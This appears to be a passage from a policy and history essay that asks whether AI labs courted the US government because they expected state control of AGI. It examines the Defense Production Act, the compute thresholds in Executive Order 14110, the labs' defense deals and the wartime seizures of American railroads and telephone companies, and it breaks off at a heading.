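Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and modelled it on emergency laws from the Second World War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) explains that the Act originally had seven parts, called titles, which together let the president requisition property, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, and force settlements in some labour disputes. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953, including the one on requisition. A president who wanted to seize a lab's models or data centres outright would therefore need another legal basis.

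Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I contains the main powers of compulsion. It lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and prioritize certain orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, a power the government used during the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production.

Title III lets the president lend to companies, guarantee their loans, promise to buy what they make, or pay for equipment in their factories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for work under the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

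Title VII contains the act's definitions and various other powers, including the authority to gather information from industry. It lets the president recruit a reserve of executives for government service. It also allows companies to make voluntary agreements with the government that carry some protection from antitrust law. Such an agreement would be one plausible way for the labs to pool their work under federal direction, as Aschenbrenner imagined.

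All three titles depend on what counts as national defense, and Congress has gradually widened the definition to cover natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have turned a tool for wartime mobilization into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Given this history, Biden's use of the Act for AI is less remarkable than it may look. Presidents had already used it for vaccines and clean energy, and few people took that as a sign that the state was about to run those industries.

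### What developers had to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The reporting duties are in section 4.2, a small part of the 36 pages the order fills in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The section gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first group was companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers had to report:

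- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response.

The second group was anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report its location and total computing power.

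The order did not require labs to get a licence to train a model, get permission to release one, or hand over its weights. A developer could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day without breaking section 4.2.

### Which models crossed the thresholds

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definitions, the reporting duties applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³.

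Anyone can estimate whether a model crosses these lines from its number of parameters (the same learned numbers) and the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

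operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters × 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens), a little over a third of the general threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
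| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Hypothetical larger Llama | 1.1 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

One of the largest models of 2024 thus fell below the general threshold, which was aimed at the next generation of models. Because the reporting duty also covered planned training, a lab could have to report a model well before finishing it.

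The biological threshold was much easier to cross. GPT-3 would have exceeded it if it had been trained mostly on DNA. The start-up EvolutionaryScale reported training its 2024 protein model, ESM3, with about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. This part of the rule could apply to a small company that few people would have expected the state to nationalize.

A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs about 10¹⁵ per second at a precision common in training, so the threshold corresponds to about 100,000 chips. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at its theoretical maximum, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed.

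These numbers were provisional. The order required Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date, so a developer below the reporting threshold in 2023 could not be sure of staying below it.

### From the first demands to the revocation

In late January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a survey that would require companies to tell her department whenever they trained a new large language model and to share their safety results. The White House announced on 29 January that it had used the Act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems.

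In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would report any covered training runs or cluster purchases they planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions. The proposal kept the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but raised the networking speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. It had already run a pilot survey that year.

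It is hard to establish how much the labs disclosed, because the Act protects confidential business information that the government collects this way and Commerce did not publish the companies' answers. The public record shows that officials demanded reports and tested a questionnaire, but not which models the replies covered or whether anyone in government acted on them. Because few models can have exceeded the general threshold while the order was in force, much of what the labs had to tell Commerce about general-purpose models probably concerned their plans.

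Opponents argued that Biden was stretching a law about production. Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Republicans called the reporting requirements "overreach". The Act lets officials survey an industry to find out whether it can supply what the country needs for its defense. Section 4.2 invoked this purpose with the phrase "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", but a shortage of language models was not a concern in 2023, and officials mainly wanted to know whether the models were dangerous. The objection had some force, although the questions about security fit the Act's purpose better than those about testing, because the military could not depend on a model that an enemy could steal or sabotage.

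No court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in section 2(ggg) of a new executive order that cancelled a long list of policies, according to a US Code note reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Commerce had not finalized its reporting rule. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could issue similar demands without asking Congress.

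### How the labs reacted and what they could infer

The industry's public response was mixed. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor, called the order another critical step forward in governing AI. NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Google and Meta, called it a "red tape wishlist" that would keep new competitors out and greatly expand federal power over innovation. A company could be polite to the White House in its own name while its trade association criticized the order. No leading lab challenged the reporting requirements in court.

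The labs' compliance is weak evidence of their motives, since refusing a demand under the Act can be a crime. The mandate also added little to the burden on companies that had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks. They may even have gained from the mandate, because it extended that burden to their rivals.

A lab that seriously feared a takeover had a reason to object even to a light reporting duty, since accepting it would help establish that the Act applied to AI. Rozenshtein thinks this precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue in 2026 that the Act did not cover AI at all. The labs may have overlooked this risk, or they may have seen it and decided that suing a friendly administration would do them more harm than good. The second possibility is compatible with the expectation motive, but also with a large company's ordinary wish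 to avoid suing its regulator.

For a lab leader in late 2023, the order was modest evidence that the state might take control of AGI. It showed that the president would use a defense law on AI without waiting for Congress, and the questions covered what officials would need to know before taking control: who held the weights, where the large clusters were and what the labs planned to train next. But a regulator worried about accidents or theft would ask much the same things. The choice of statute also has a mundane explanation, which is that the White House wanted binding rules, Congress had not passed any, and the Act already gave the president the power to require answers.

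The Cairo Review gives the mandate more weight, treating reporting as the first of three stages on the way to state control. The second is conditions on training and release, and the third is the integration of labs into defense and intelligence work. In its view, the order made it normal to treat large models and computing clusters as national-security assets that the state deserves exceptional insight into.

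Events did not follow those stages closely. The Trump administration removed the mandatory reports in January 2025, and 13 months later it threatened to use Title I. Its officials had not first built up a reporting system and found it inadequate. The 2023 order may have made the threat easier to defend legally, but it is hard to argue that the order led to it.

Reporting might even reduce the pressure for a takeover. The Cairo Review lists "loss of visibility", when officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capabilities, among the events that could push Washington towards tighter control. A lab that accepted this reasoning might welcome a reporting duty, especially if it also applied to rivals that disclosed less. But that would be a reason to support the 2023 order however likely the lab thought it was to be nationalized.

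### What Title I could compel from an AI company

Requiring a company to answer questions is very different from requiring it to supply its product. In an analysis written the day after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Rozenshtein shows that the strength of the government's position would depend on exactly what it demanded.

The legally safest demand is priority, which would require a lab to serve defense users before other customers of the same model. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers it well established. It could still hurt a lab that was short of computing power, because commercial customers would have to wait.

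The powers to compel contracts and allocate services go further, and courts have rarely had to define their limits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that the government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think officials can make a company supply something it does not normally sell. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to allow this.

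Commerce's regulation lets companies reject a priority order for an item they don't supply or a service they don't perform, unless the department directs otherwise. Judges might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they are reluctant to read vast powers into ambiguous laws. The doctrine would help a lab less here than in most disputes, because Congress plainly wrote the Act to let presidents direct industry. But a demand becomes harder to defend the further it departs from priority access to an existing product.

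Much therefore depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. Anthropic's contract prohibited the Pentagon from using its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If the government demanded Claude without those restrictions, it could argue that it was asking for an existing product, because the weights and capabilities would be the same and only the terms of sale would differ. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, which seems to cover terms of sale.

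Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer anyone an unrestricted Claude. The regulations also let a company turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

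Forced retraining would be a harder case for the government. Developers build some safeguards into a model through training, so deleting a contract clause does not remove them. If officials ordered Anthropic to train a version of Claude without these safeguards, the result would look much more like a new product. The government would have one textual argument, because the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. But the order would require Anthropic's engineers to build something the company had decided not to make.

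Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that fills procedural gaps, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly authorizes the government to compel companies. The government would therefore start from a stronger position than the FBI, though a court might still hesitate. Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are expression and that the First Amendment protects it from having to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected speech, but it has not decided whether training a model is.

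If this analysis is right, the Act is a fairly good tool for getting access to what a lab already sells, but a doubtful one for directing its research. A government AGI project would need to direct research, since officials would have to decide what to train and when to stop. A lab leader who read the statute closely in 2023 might reasonably have worried more about losing control over who used the company's models than about losing the company.

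The statute can still influence a lab that would probably win in court. Bullock expects that a lab would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Many executives would rather negotiate. Baker observes that having a power available is sometimes enough for the government to get a result through consultation. This partly supports the bargaining argument for early cooperation, because a lab can make concessions to avoid an order without ever learning whether the order would have been lawful.

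### The renewal of the Act in 2026

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress moved the expiry date from September 2025 to 30 September 2026, then extended it by only ten weeks in a stopgap spending bill. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes the date to 11 December 2026 and leaves the president's powers unchanged. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that it became law in early September.

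Those majorities voted to keep the government open, so the votes are weak evidence of support for the Act. In late November, Congress still had to agree on full-year spending or another stopgap before 11 December, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), so in early December the Act was still in force but due to expire within days.

A separate House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the DPA until September 2031 and restrict Title I. The president can use the title whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense, but under the bill he could use the priority powers only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service noted that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

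The committee voted seven weeks after the Pentagon's threat. When the Pentagon made the threat, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that turning the Act against American companies would shatter the bipartisan consensus behind it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports. The unanimous vote suggests that both parties were willing to narrow the president's discretion, though members may have been thinking of energy or medical supplies as much as AI. A determined president could still get around the new limit by declaring a national emergency himself.

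A lab also could not rely on the Act expiring. It lapsed in October 1990, but Congress renewed it in August 1991 and made the renewal retroactive to the day of the lapse.

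## Whether the timing of the labs' moves fits the claim

President Biden's reporting mandate lasted less than 15 months. The labs began cooperating with the government before the mandate took effect, and they took on more defense work after President Trump revoked it. Some of their moves helped shape rules or showed officials what new models could do, while others gave military and intelligence users access to the labs' models.

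| Date | Move | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make voluntary commitments at the White House | Rules and visibility |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI removes the words "military and warfare" from the list of banned uses in its policy | Defense |
| 26 June 2024 | Anthropic lets selected agencies use its model Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | Defense |
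| 29 August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let the US AI Safety Institute test major models before release | Rules and visibility |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to defense agencies and contractors | Defense |
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon offer Claude for classified work | Defense |
| 4 December 2024 | OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril agree to work on defenses against drones | Defense |
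| 4 February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Defense |
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each | Defense |

These are the dates the companies and agencies announced the moves, except for OpenAI's policy change, which the company made without announcing it.

### Commitments and testing agreements

The idea that labs courted governments because they expected the state to take control of AGI fits the White House commitments and the testing agreements better than it fits the defense moves. A lab that sells software to the Pentagon makes money whether or not the state ever takes control, but the commitments and testing agreements weren't sales. Showing officials an unreleased model takes staff time and gives up some secrecy, and in return the lab mainly gets their trust and some influence over how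 the government tests AI. Those benefits matter more to a company that expects the officials to have power over it later.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons or copying themselves, and to guard the weights of unreleased models against thieves and disloyal staff. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and with one another.

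Biden and Vice President Harris had called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that May. The companies then asked the White House for another meeting, on cybersecurity threats. The bargaining argument predicts this kind of early approach, made with no contract at stake. But any company with valuable secrets might want the government's help protecting them.

The terms of the commitments fit an expectation of ordinary regulation better than one of state control. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than any already released, so they did not apply to the products the companies were selling. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they evidently saw them as a substitute for rules they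 expected. Economists' work on self-regulation predicts this behaviour.

Eight more companies had signed by that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It is unlikely that all 15 signatories expected the state to take control of AGI. A few may have, but the others had enough reason to sign without that expectation.

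The testing agreements of August 2024 required more of the labs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, study risks jointly with the companies, and suggest safety improvements. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were part of the announcement. Both accepted real scrutiny that no law required, which is about the closest the chronology comes to how labs would act if they courted governments because they expected the state to take control of AGI.

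But the labs also had a more immediate reason to sign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reports that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. A lab that preferred voluntary federal tests to a binding state law would have wanted to show that the voluntary tests worked.

Before its agreement with the American government, Anthropic had also given early access to Britain. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* says that the British AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the American institute. Britain cannot nationalize a company in San Francisco, so fear of a takeover does little to explain this. A belief that governments should test models easily explains the British testing, and would also explain the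 American agreement.

### Usage limits and defense sales

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (The Intercept, 2024) reported that the new version still banned developing or using weapons but left out "military and warfare". A spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the new policy was meant to allow "the ability to have these discussions". This suggests the omission was not an editing accident, even though OpenAI reorganised the whole document that day, as *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) recorded.

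This is the most interesting of the defense moves because it came so early. Two months before, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had said that most AI on offer was not mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles, so OpenAI was not chasing a large contract that was about to go to a competitor, but it could already see a market. Its main investor, Microsoft, was a major defense contractor and resold OpenAI's software. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that by October 2024 the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI, each worth between $4 million and $60 million. By then, OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies.

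Anthropic's June 2024 exceptions were narrow. They let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of possible military action, but kept the bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking. Dario Amodei had talked to Ezra Klein about the government "stewarding" dangerous models about two months earlier, so Anthropic's move towards the state came unusually soon after one of its leaders had stated such an expectation.

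The content of the exceptions fits the claim less well. They covered only models at AI safety level 2, and Amodei had said it would be time to think about stewardship at level 4. Anthropic was therefore giving the government access to models that he thought did not yet call for stewardship. It may have wanted to get to know the officials well before models reached level 4, or it may simply have been selling the models it had.

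AI labs announced a series of defense deals in the autumn of 2024. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 24 October, Biden (2024) told the defense and intelligence agencies to make much more use of frontier AI. He wanted simpler purchasing, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete, and he put the office of his chief of staff in charge of speeding up permits for AI infrastructure. OpenAI (2024) said the same day that the new framework opened up the potential for more national security work. Meta made its announcement 11 days after the memorandum, Anthropic announced its deal with Palantir after 14 days, and OpenAI announced its deal with Anduril after 41.

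The memorandum alone can't have caused all this. Meta named 14 partners, more than a company could plausibly sign up in 11 days, and the recommendations on purchasing were not due until the following May. But the labs had probably heard from officials what was coming. Biden described AI expertise as concentrated in the private sector and wanted the government to work in partnership with industry. A lab leader who read the memorandum that week would have learned that the state was becoming an eager customer, but would have found much less reason to expect a government AGI project.

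The deals looked like ordinary business. Palantir announced that Claude would run inside its software on a system accredited for classified work, and the Anthropic executive quoted was the head of sales and partnerships. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it had supported the American military since June 2024, before that announcement.

OpenAI went closer to combat by partnering with Anduril. Under the agreement that Anduril (2024) announced, OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and help soldiers detect and respond to drones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into defense. Altman said the partnership would also help the national security community understand the technology. A lab would want this if it expected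 that community to have power over it one day, but suppliers also say such things to new customers.

Google held out longest. Its 2018 principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*. They also ruled out AI made primarily for surveillance, as Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) points out. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced its new principles, Google justified them by citing global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead.

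Google also wrote that AGI was "coming into sharper focus", whereas Meta, Palantir and Anduril had not mentioned AGI in their announcements. But the remark comes near the end of the post, in a passage about AGI's effects on society and the need for safeguards, and Google did not connect it with weapons or state control.

When the Pentagon made its awards in July 2025, at least one winner, Anthropic, was already a well-established supplier, with custom-built Claude Gov models in use at national security agencies. The awards were modest. The Pentagon office responsible for AI capped each company's award at $200 million and did not guarantee that amount (CDAO, 2025). *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the awards ran for two years, so a lab could earn at most $100 million a year on average. The data-centre deal that Altman described to Trump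 that January was worth $100 billion, 500 times the ceiling for each company.

A contract that small gives a company little reason to reverse a public pledge unless it hopes for something larger to follow. It might hope for good standing with the officials who will one day decide the lab's fate, but it might equally hope for a larger contract.

### The moves and the reporting mandate

The companies made the voluntary commitments more than three months before the mandate under the Defense Production Act, so the mandate cannot have caused them. That fits the expectation motive, which predicts that companies would volunteer before anyone compelled them. But the government had already told them to expect rules, because the White House said on the day of the signing that it was drafting an executive order.

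Six of the nine moves happened while the mandate was in force, but only the testing agreements had much to do with it. The government had set up the AI Safety Institute after the executive order, and NIST described the tests as building on both the order and the commitments. By contrast, the duty to report on training runs gave labs no reason to sell software to the Pentagon.

Google dropped its weapons pledge 15 days after Trump revoked the order, and the Pentagon contracts followed in July. If the labs had taken on defense work to placate a government that was using a defense law on them, they should have done less of it after the order was revoked, but they did more. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, the incoming administration had signalled the repeal during the transition, so the pressure had begun to lift before the inauguration. OpenAI partnered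 with Anduril during the transition.

This is good evidence that the labs were not just reacting to the mandate. It is weaker evidence against the expectation motive, because a leader who thought the state would take control in 2028 had no reason to relax when one order ended in 2025. But such a leader would have wanted to keep showing officials the lab's work, and all the main moves after August 2024 were in defense, which fits companies following a customer. The labs may also have felt that the agreements they had already signed were enough.

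### What the rival explanations predict

The usual alternative explanations for why the labs courted governments each imply a different pattern of moves. The prospect of ordinary regulation should be counted among these explanations because it fits the labs' commitments well.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Moves that fit it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Defense moves grow with the Pentagon's demand, and labs do little unpaid work | The commitments, the testing agreements and Meta's opening of Llama |
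| Rivalry with China | Labs drop their limits on military work as Chinese AI improves, whoever is president | The commitments and the testing agreements |
| Copying competitors | One lab moves first and the others follow within months | The commitments, which seven companies made together, and OpenAI's policy change, which came first |
| Help with power and land | Labs court the officials who control permits, most of all when they plan large data centres | The four moves before October 2024 |
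| Change of administration | Moves cluster after the election of 5 November 2024 | The first five moves, and probably Anthropic's deal with Palantir |
| Ordinary regulation | Labs make joint pledges and offer tests as new rules approach | Most of the defense moves |

The last three moves (Anduril, Google's pledge and the Pentagon contracts) attracted much of the attention. They fit the expectation motive as well as every explanation in the table except ordinary regulation, so they cannot help to choose between those explanations.

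The change of administration doesn't explain why the labs began courting the government. Meta made its announcement the day before the election. Palantir announced its deal with Anthropic two days after the election, but Claude was already available in Palantir's software by then, so the companies must have agreed to the deal before the result was known. The new president may still have sped up the labs' moves or made them easier to defend in public.

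The explanation that labs wanted help with power and land fits the timing better from October 2024 onwards. In its response to Biden's memorandum, OpenAI singled out chips, power generation and data centres as areas where it agreed with the White House. Altman's call to Trump, then the incoming president, shows how easily the explanations overlap. According to The Japan Times, Altman presented the data centres as the way to reach AGI before Chinese competitors.

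Meta, Anduril and OpenAI publicly cited competition with China among their reasons, and Google cited global competition more generally. This is the reason most likely to please officials, so citing it is weak evidence of the companies' motives. The rivalry also predates the moves. Elon Musk shared his worries about it with his OpenAI co-founders in 2017, and a year later Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. Something else must have changed by 2024, perhaps the quality of Chinese models or the usefulness of American ones to the military.

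The labs are more likely to have copied one another when their moves came months apart than when they came days apart. McKay, in *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*, places Anthropic's deal among similar ones by other AI vendors, who wanted both money and a deeper role in national security. Meta's announcement came only three days before Anthropic's, too soon for either to have prompted the other. But Lazzaro reports that Microsoft and Palantir had begun offering OpenAI's GPT-4 to agencies in classified settings that August, three months before Palantir offered Claude. Google moved after its main American competitors, as one would expect of a company that had explicitly promised restraint and did not want to be the first to abandon it.

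The revenue motive explains the commitments and the tests least well, but the other explanations also struggle with those. It explains OpenAI's early policy change better than it may seem to, because companies often prepare for a market before it is large. That leaves fairly little for the expectation of state control to explain. It might account for some of the labs' willingness to be tested, and for why OpenAI wanted to talk to the Pentagon as early as January 2024, but both can be adequately explained without it.

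### Comparing the labs

Meta is the best comparison, because its leaders said less about AGI and the state than Altman or Amodei did. When Clegg explained the decision to open Llama to defense users in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), he wrote about maintaining aircraft, tracking terrorist finance and making American open-source models the global standard before China's could be. Meta does not charge for Llama, so direct sales cannot have been the reason either.

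Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, thinks Meta acted partly because of a wider threat to open models. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an old version of Llama. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, an export control bill. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), the bill could in effect have stopped American developers from releasing models whose weights anyone can download. Meyer doubts that Meta assembled so many partners in response to the Reuters story alone.

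If he is right, Meta courted the government partly because it feared state control, though not the kind the expectation motive refers to. A law that forbids a company to release its main AI product would be soft nationalization as defined here. But the fear came from a bill in Congress and a story about a model with 13 billion parameters, which was far from the frontier. Meta could have feared what Washington would do in the next year without any belief about AGI or who would control it.

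Meta's timing counts against the claim that the labs sought defense work because they expected the state to take control of AGI. Meta talked less about AGI than OpenAI and Anthropic did, but it opened its models to the military ten months after OpenAI changed its policy and three days before Anthropic announced its deal with Palantir. If expecting a takeover had driven the labs towards the Pentagon, Meta should have moved well after them or not at all.

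The testing agreements show the opposite pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives had spoken most about AGI and governments, both signed, and Meta was not part of the announcement. But Google was not part of it either, even though Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been talking about AGI for years. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both young companies that depended on selling access to closed models, and both had founders who had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

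There are too few labs to settle the matter. Of the five best-known ones (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), two signed testing agreements that August. Five labs make ten possible pairs, so a random pick would have a one in ten chance of selecting the two whose leaders talked most about AGI. If Google counts as a third lab of that kind, the chance that both signatories would come from the group rises to three in ten.

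Even those odds make the comparison look stronger than it is, because they treat the labs as independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the companies hire each other's staff, and all of them deal with the same few officials. Anyone who sorts the labs into groups today also already knows which ones signed. One more signature, from Google or Meta, would make the pattern look quite different.

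## Companies whose operations the US government seized

Early cooperation with the state benefits a company's owners only if governments treat cooperative owners better than resistant ones after taking control. The US government has taken over businesses several times, mostly in wartime. In 1918 it took over the telephone and telegraph companies. One cooperated and another resisted, so comparing how the government treated them is about the closest thing to a historical test.

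### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

President Woodrow Wilson announced on 26 December 1917 that the government would run the American railroads, which were close to collapse. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, attribute the crisis to years of mismanagement, tight limits on rates and a surge of wartime traffic to the Atlantic ports. Congress had authorized such a takeover in a 1916 army spending law. The railroads' owners supported the takeover because they had long wanted a single body to coordinate the industry and restrain competition.

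The Federal Control Act of March 1918 (U.S. Congress, 1918) capped each railroad's yearly compensation at its average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. A company that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million could receive up to $10 million a year, even if its line lost money under government control. If the line earned $15 million, the government kept the extra $5 million.

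A company also had to lose something to receive compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court later denied it to a railroad that the government had nominally taken over but left to run as before, because the takeover had not made the company poorer. By the same reasoning, a lab might be paid nothing for state control that restricted its decisions without reducing its income.

Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the government, raised rates by 28 percent. He also raised wages and extended the eight-hour day to all rail workers, and the system ran a substantial deficit. The owners were in no hurry to get their lines back, because McAdoo had been more generous with rates than their peacetime regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission.

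Wilson had asked Congress to guarantee that the government would keep the railroads in good repair, according to Financial History (2024). *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads* reports that the railroad administration ordered more than 100,000 new cars and 1,930 locomotives for $380 million. But these orders do not show that the government maintained the track well, and many companies later claimed that it had neglected maintenance.

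The owners got their lines back on 1 March 1920, under the Transportation Act. It let railroads pool their business with the commission's approval and let the commission set minimum rates, which protected them from price wars. It also made the most profitable lines subsidize weaker ones. For two years, the commission had to aim for a 5.5 percent return on investment when it set rates for groups of railroads. Janson and Yoo say the act guaranteed this return, but because the target applied to groups, no single company could count on earning it.

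### Telephone and telegraph, 1918 to 1919

Government ownership of telephones was a familiar idea by 1918. Britain had nationalized its system in 1911, and Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had wanted the United States to do the same since 1913. A newspaper report from December 1913, *Mackay Opposes Sec. Burleson*, names two prominent opponents of his plan, Theodore Vail and Clarence Mackay. Vail was president of AT&T, which ran the Bell System, the largest telephone network. Mackay was president of Postal Telegraph, Western Union's main competitor in the telegraph business.

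AT&T proposed a regulated private monopoly as an alternative to nationalization. In the same month it settled an antitrust dispute by promising to stop buying direct competitors, to sell its stake in Western Union and to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines. Janson and Yoo report that this settlement diverted Wilson from nationalization, so the concessions may have helped delay a takeover by more than four years.

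The war revived the idea, and Congress received a bill for a temporary takeover on 27 June 1918. Wilson signed it on 16 July. He had given assurances that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike, but he ordered the takeover six days after signing the bill, even though the union had called off its strike.

It is unclear whether AT&T wanted this. According to company legend, Vail had suggested it to Wilson. But an AT&T vice president later testified that he had tried to speak at the hearings and that both committees had turned him away. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), which reproduces many of AT&T's internal papers, found no record that the company had taken a position on the bill.

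#### Vail's terms

Vail had no agreement with the government when Burleson summoned him to Washington two days before the takeover. On the way, he told colleagues that he had never felt so helpless. He promised Burleson the company's full support and said of the compensation, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson had expected Vail to be a selfish autocrat but came to treat him as a confidential adviser. This account comes from Vail's biographer, who may have flattered both men.

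In October AT&T proposed detailed terms, and Burleson accepted them the next day. The government would pay the system's expenses, taxes, interest and usual dividends, set aside 5.72 percent a year for depreciation, and protect the company from claims. A lawyer for an AT&T subsidiary called the contract "a distinct triumph for Mr. Vail". He wanted to show it to Alabama's regulators because the subsidiary was claiming 5.75 percent for depreciation in a rate case there. The city of Birmingham thought the figure should be below 4 percent.

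AT&T's managers kept their jobs and gained influence over the rest of the industry. From January 1919, a board of four company executives, two of them from AT&T, ran all the telephone and telegraph lines day to day.

#### Mackay's resistance

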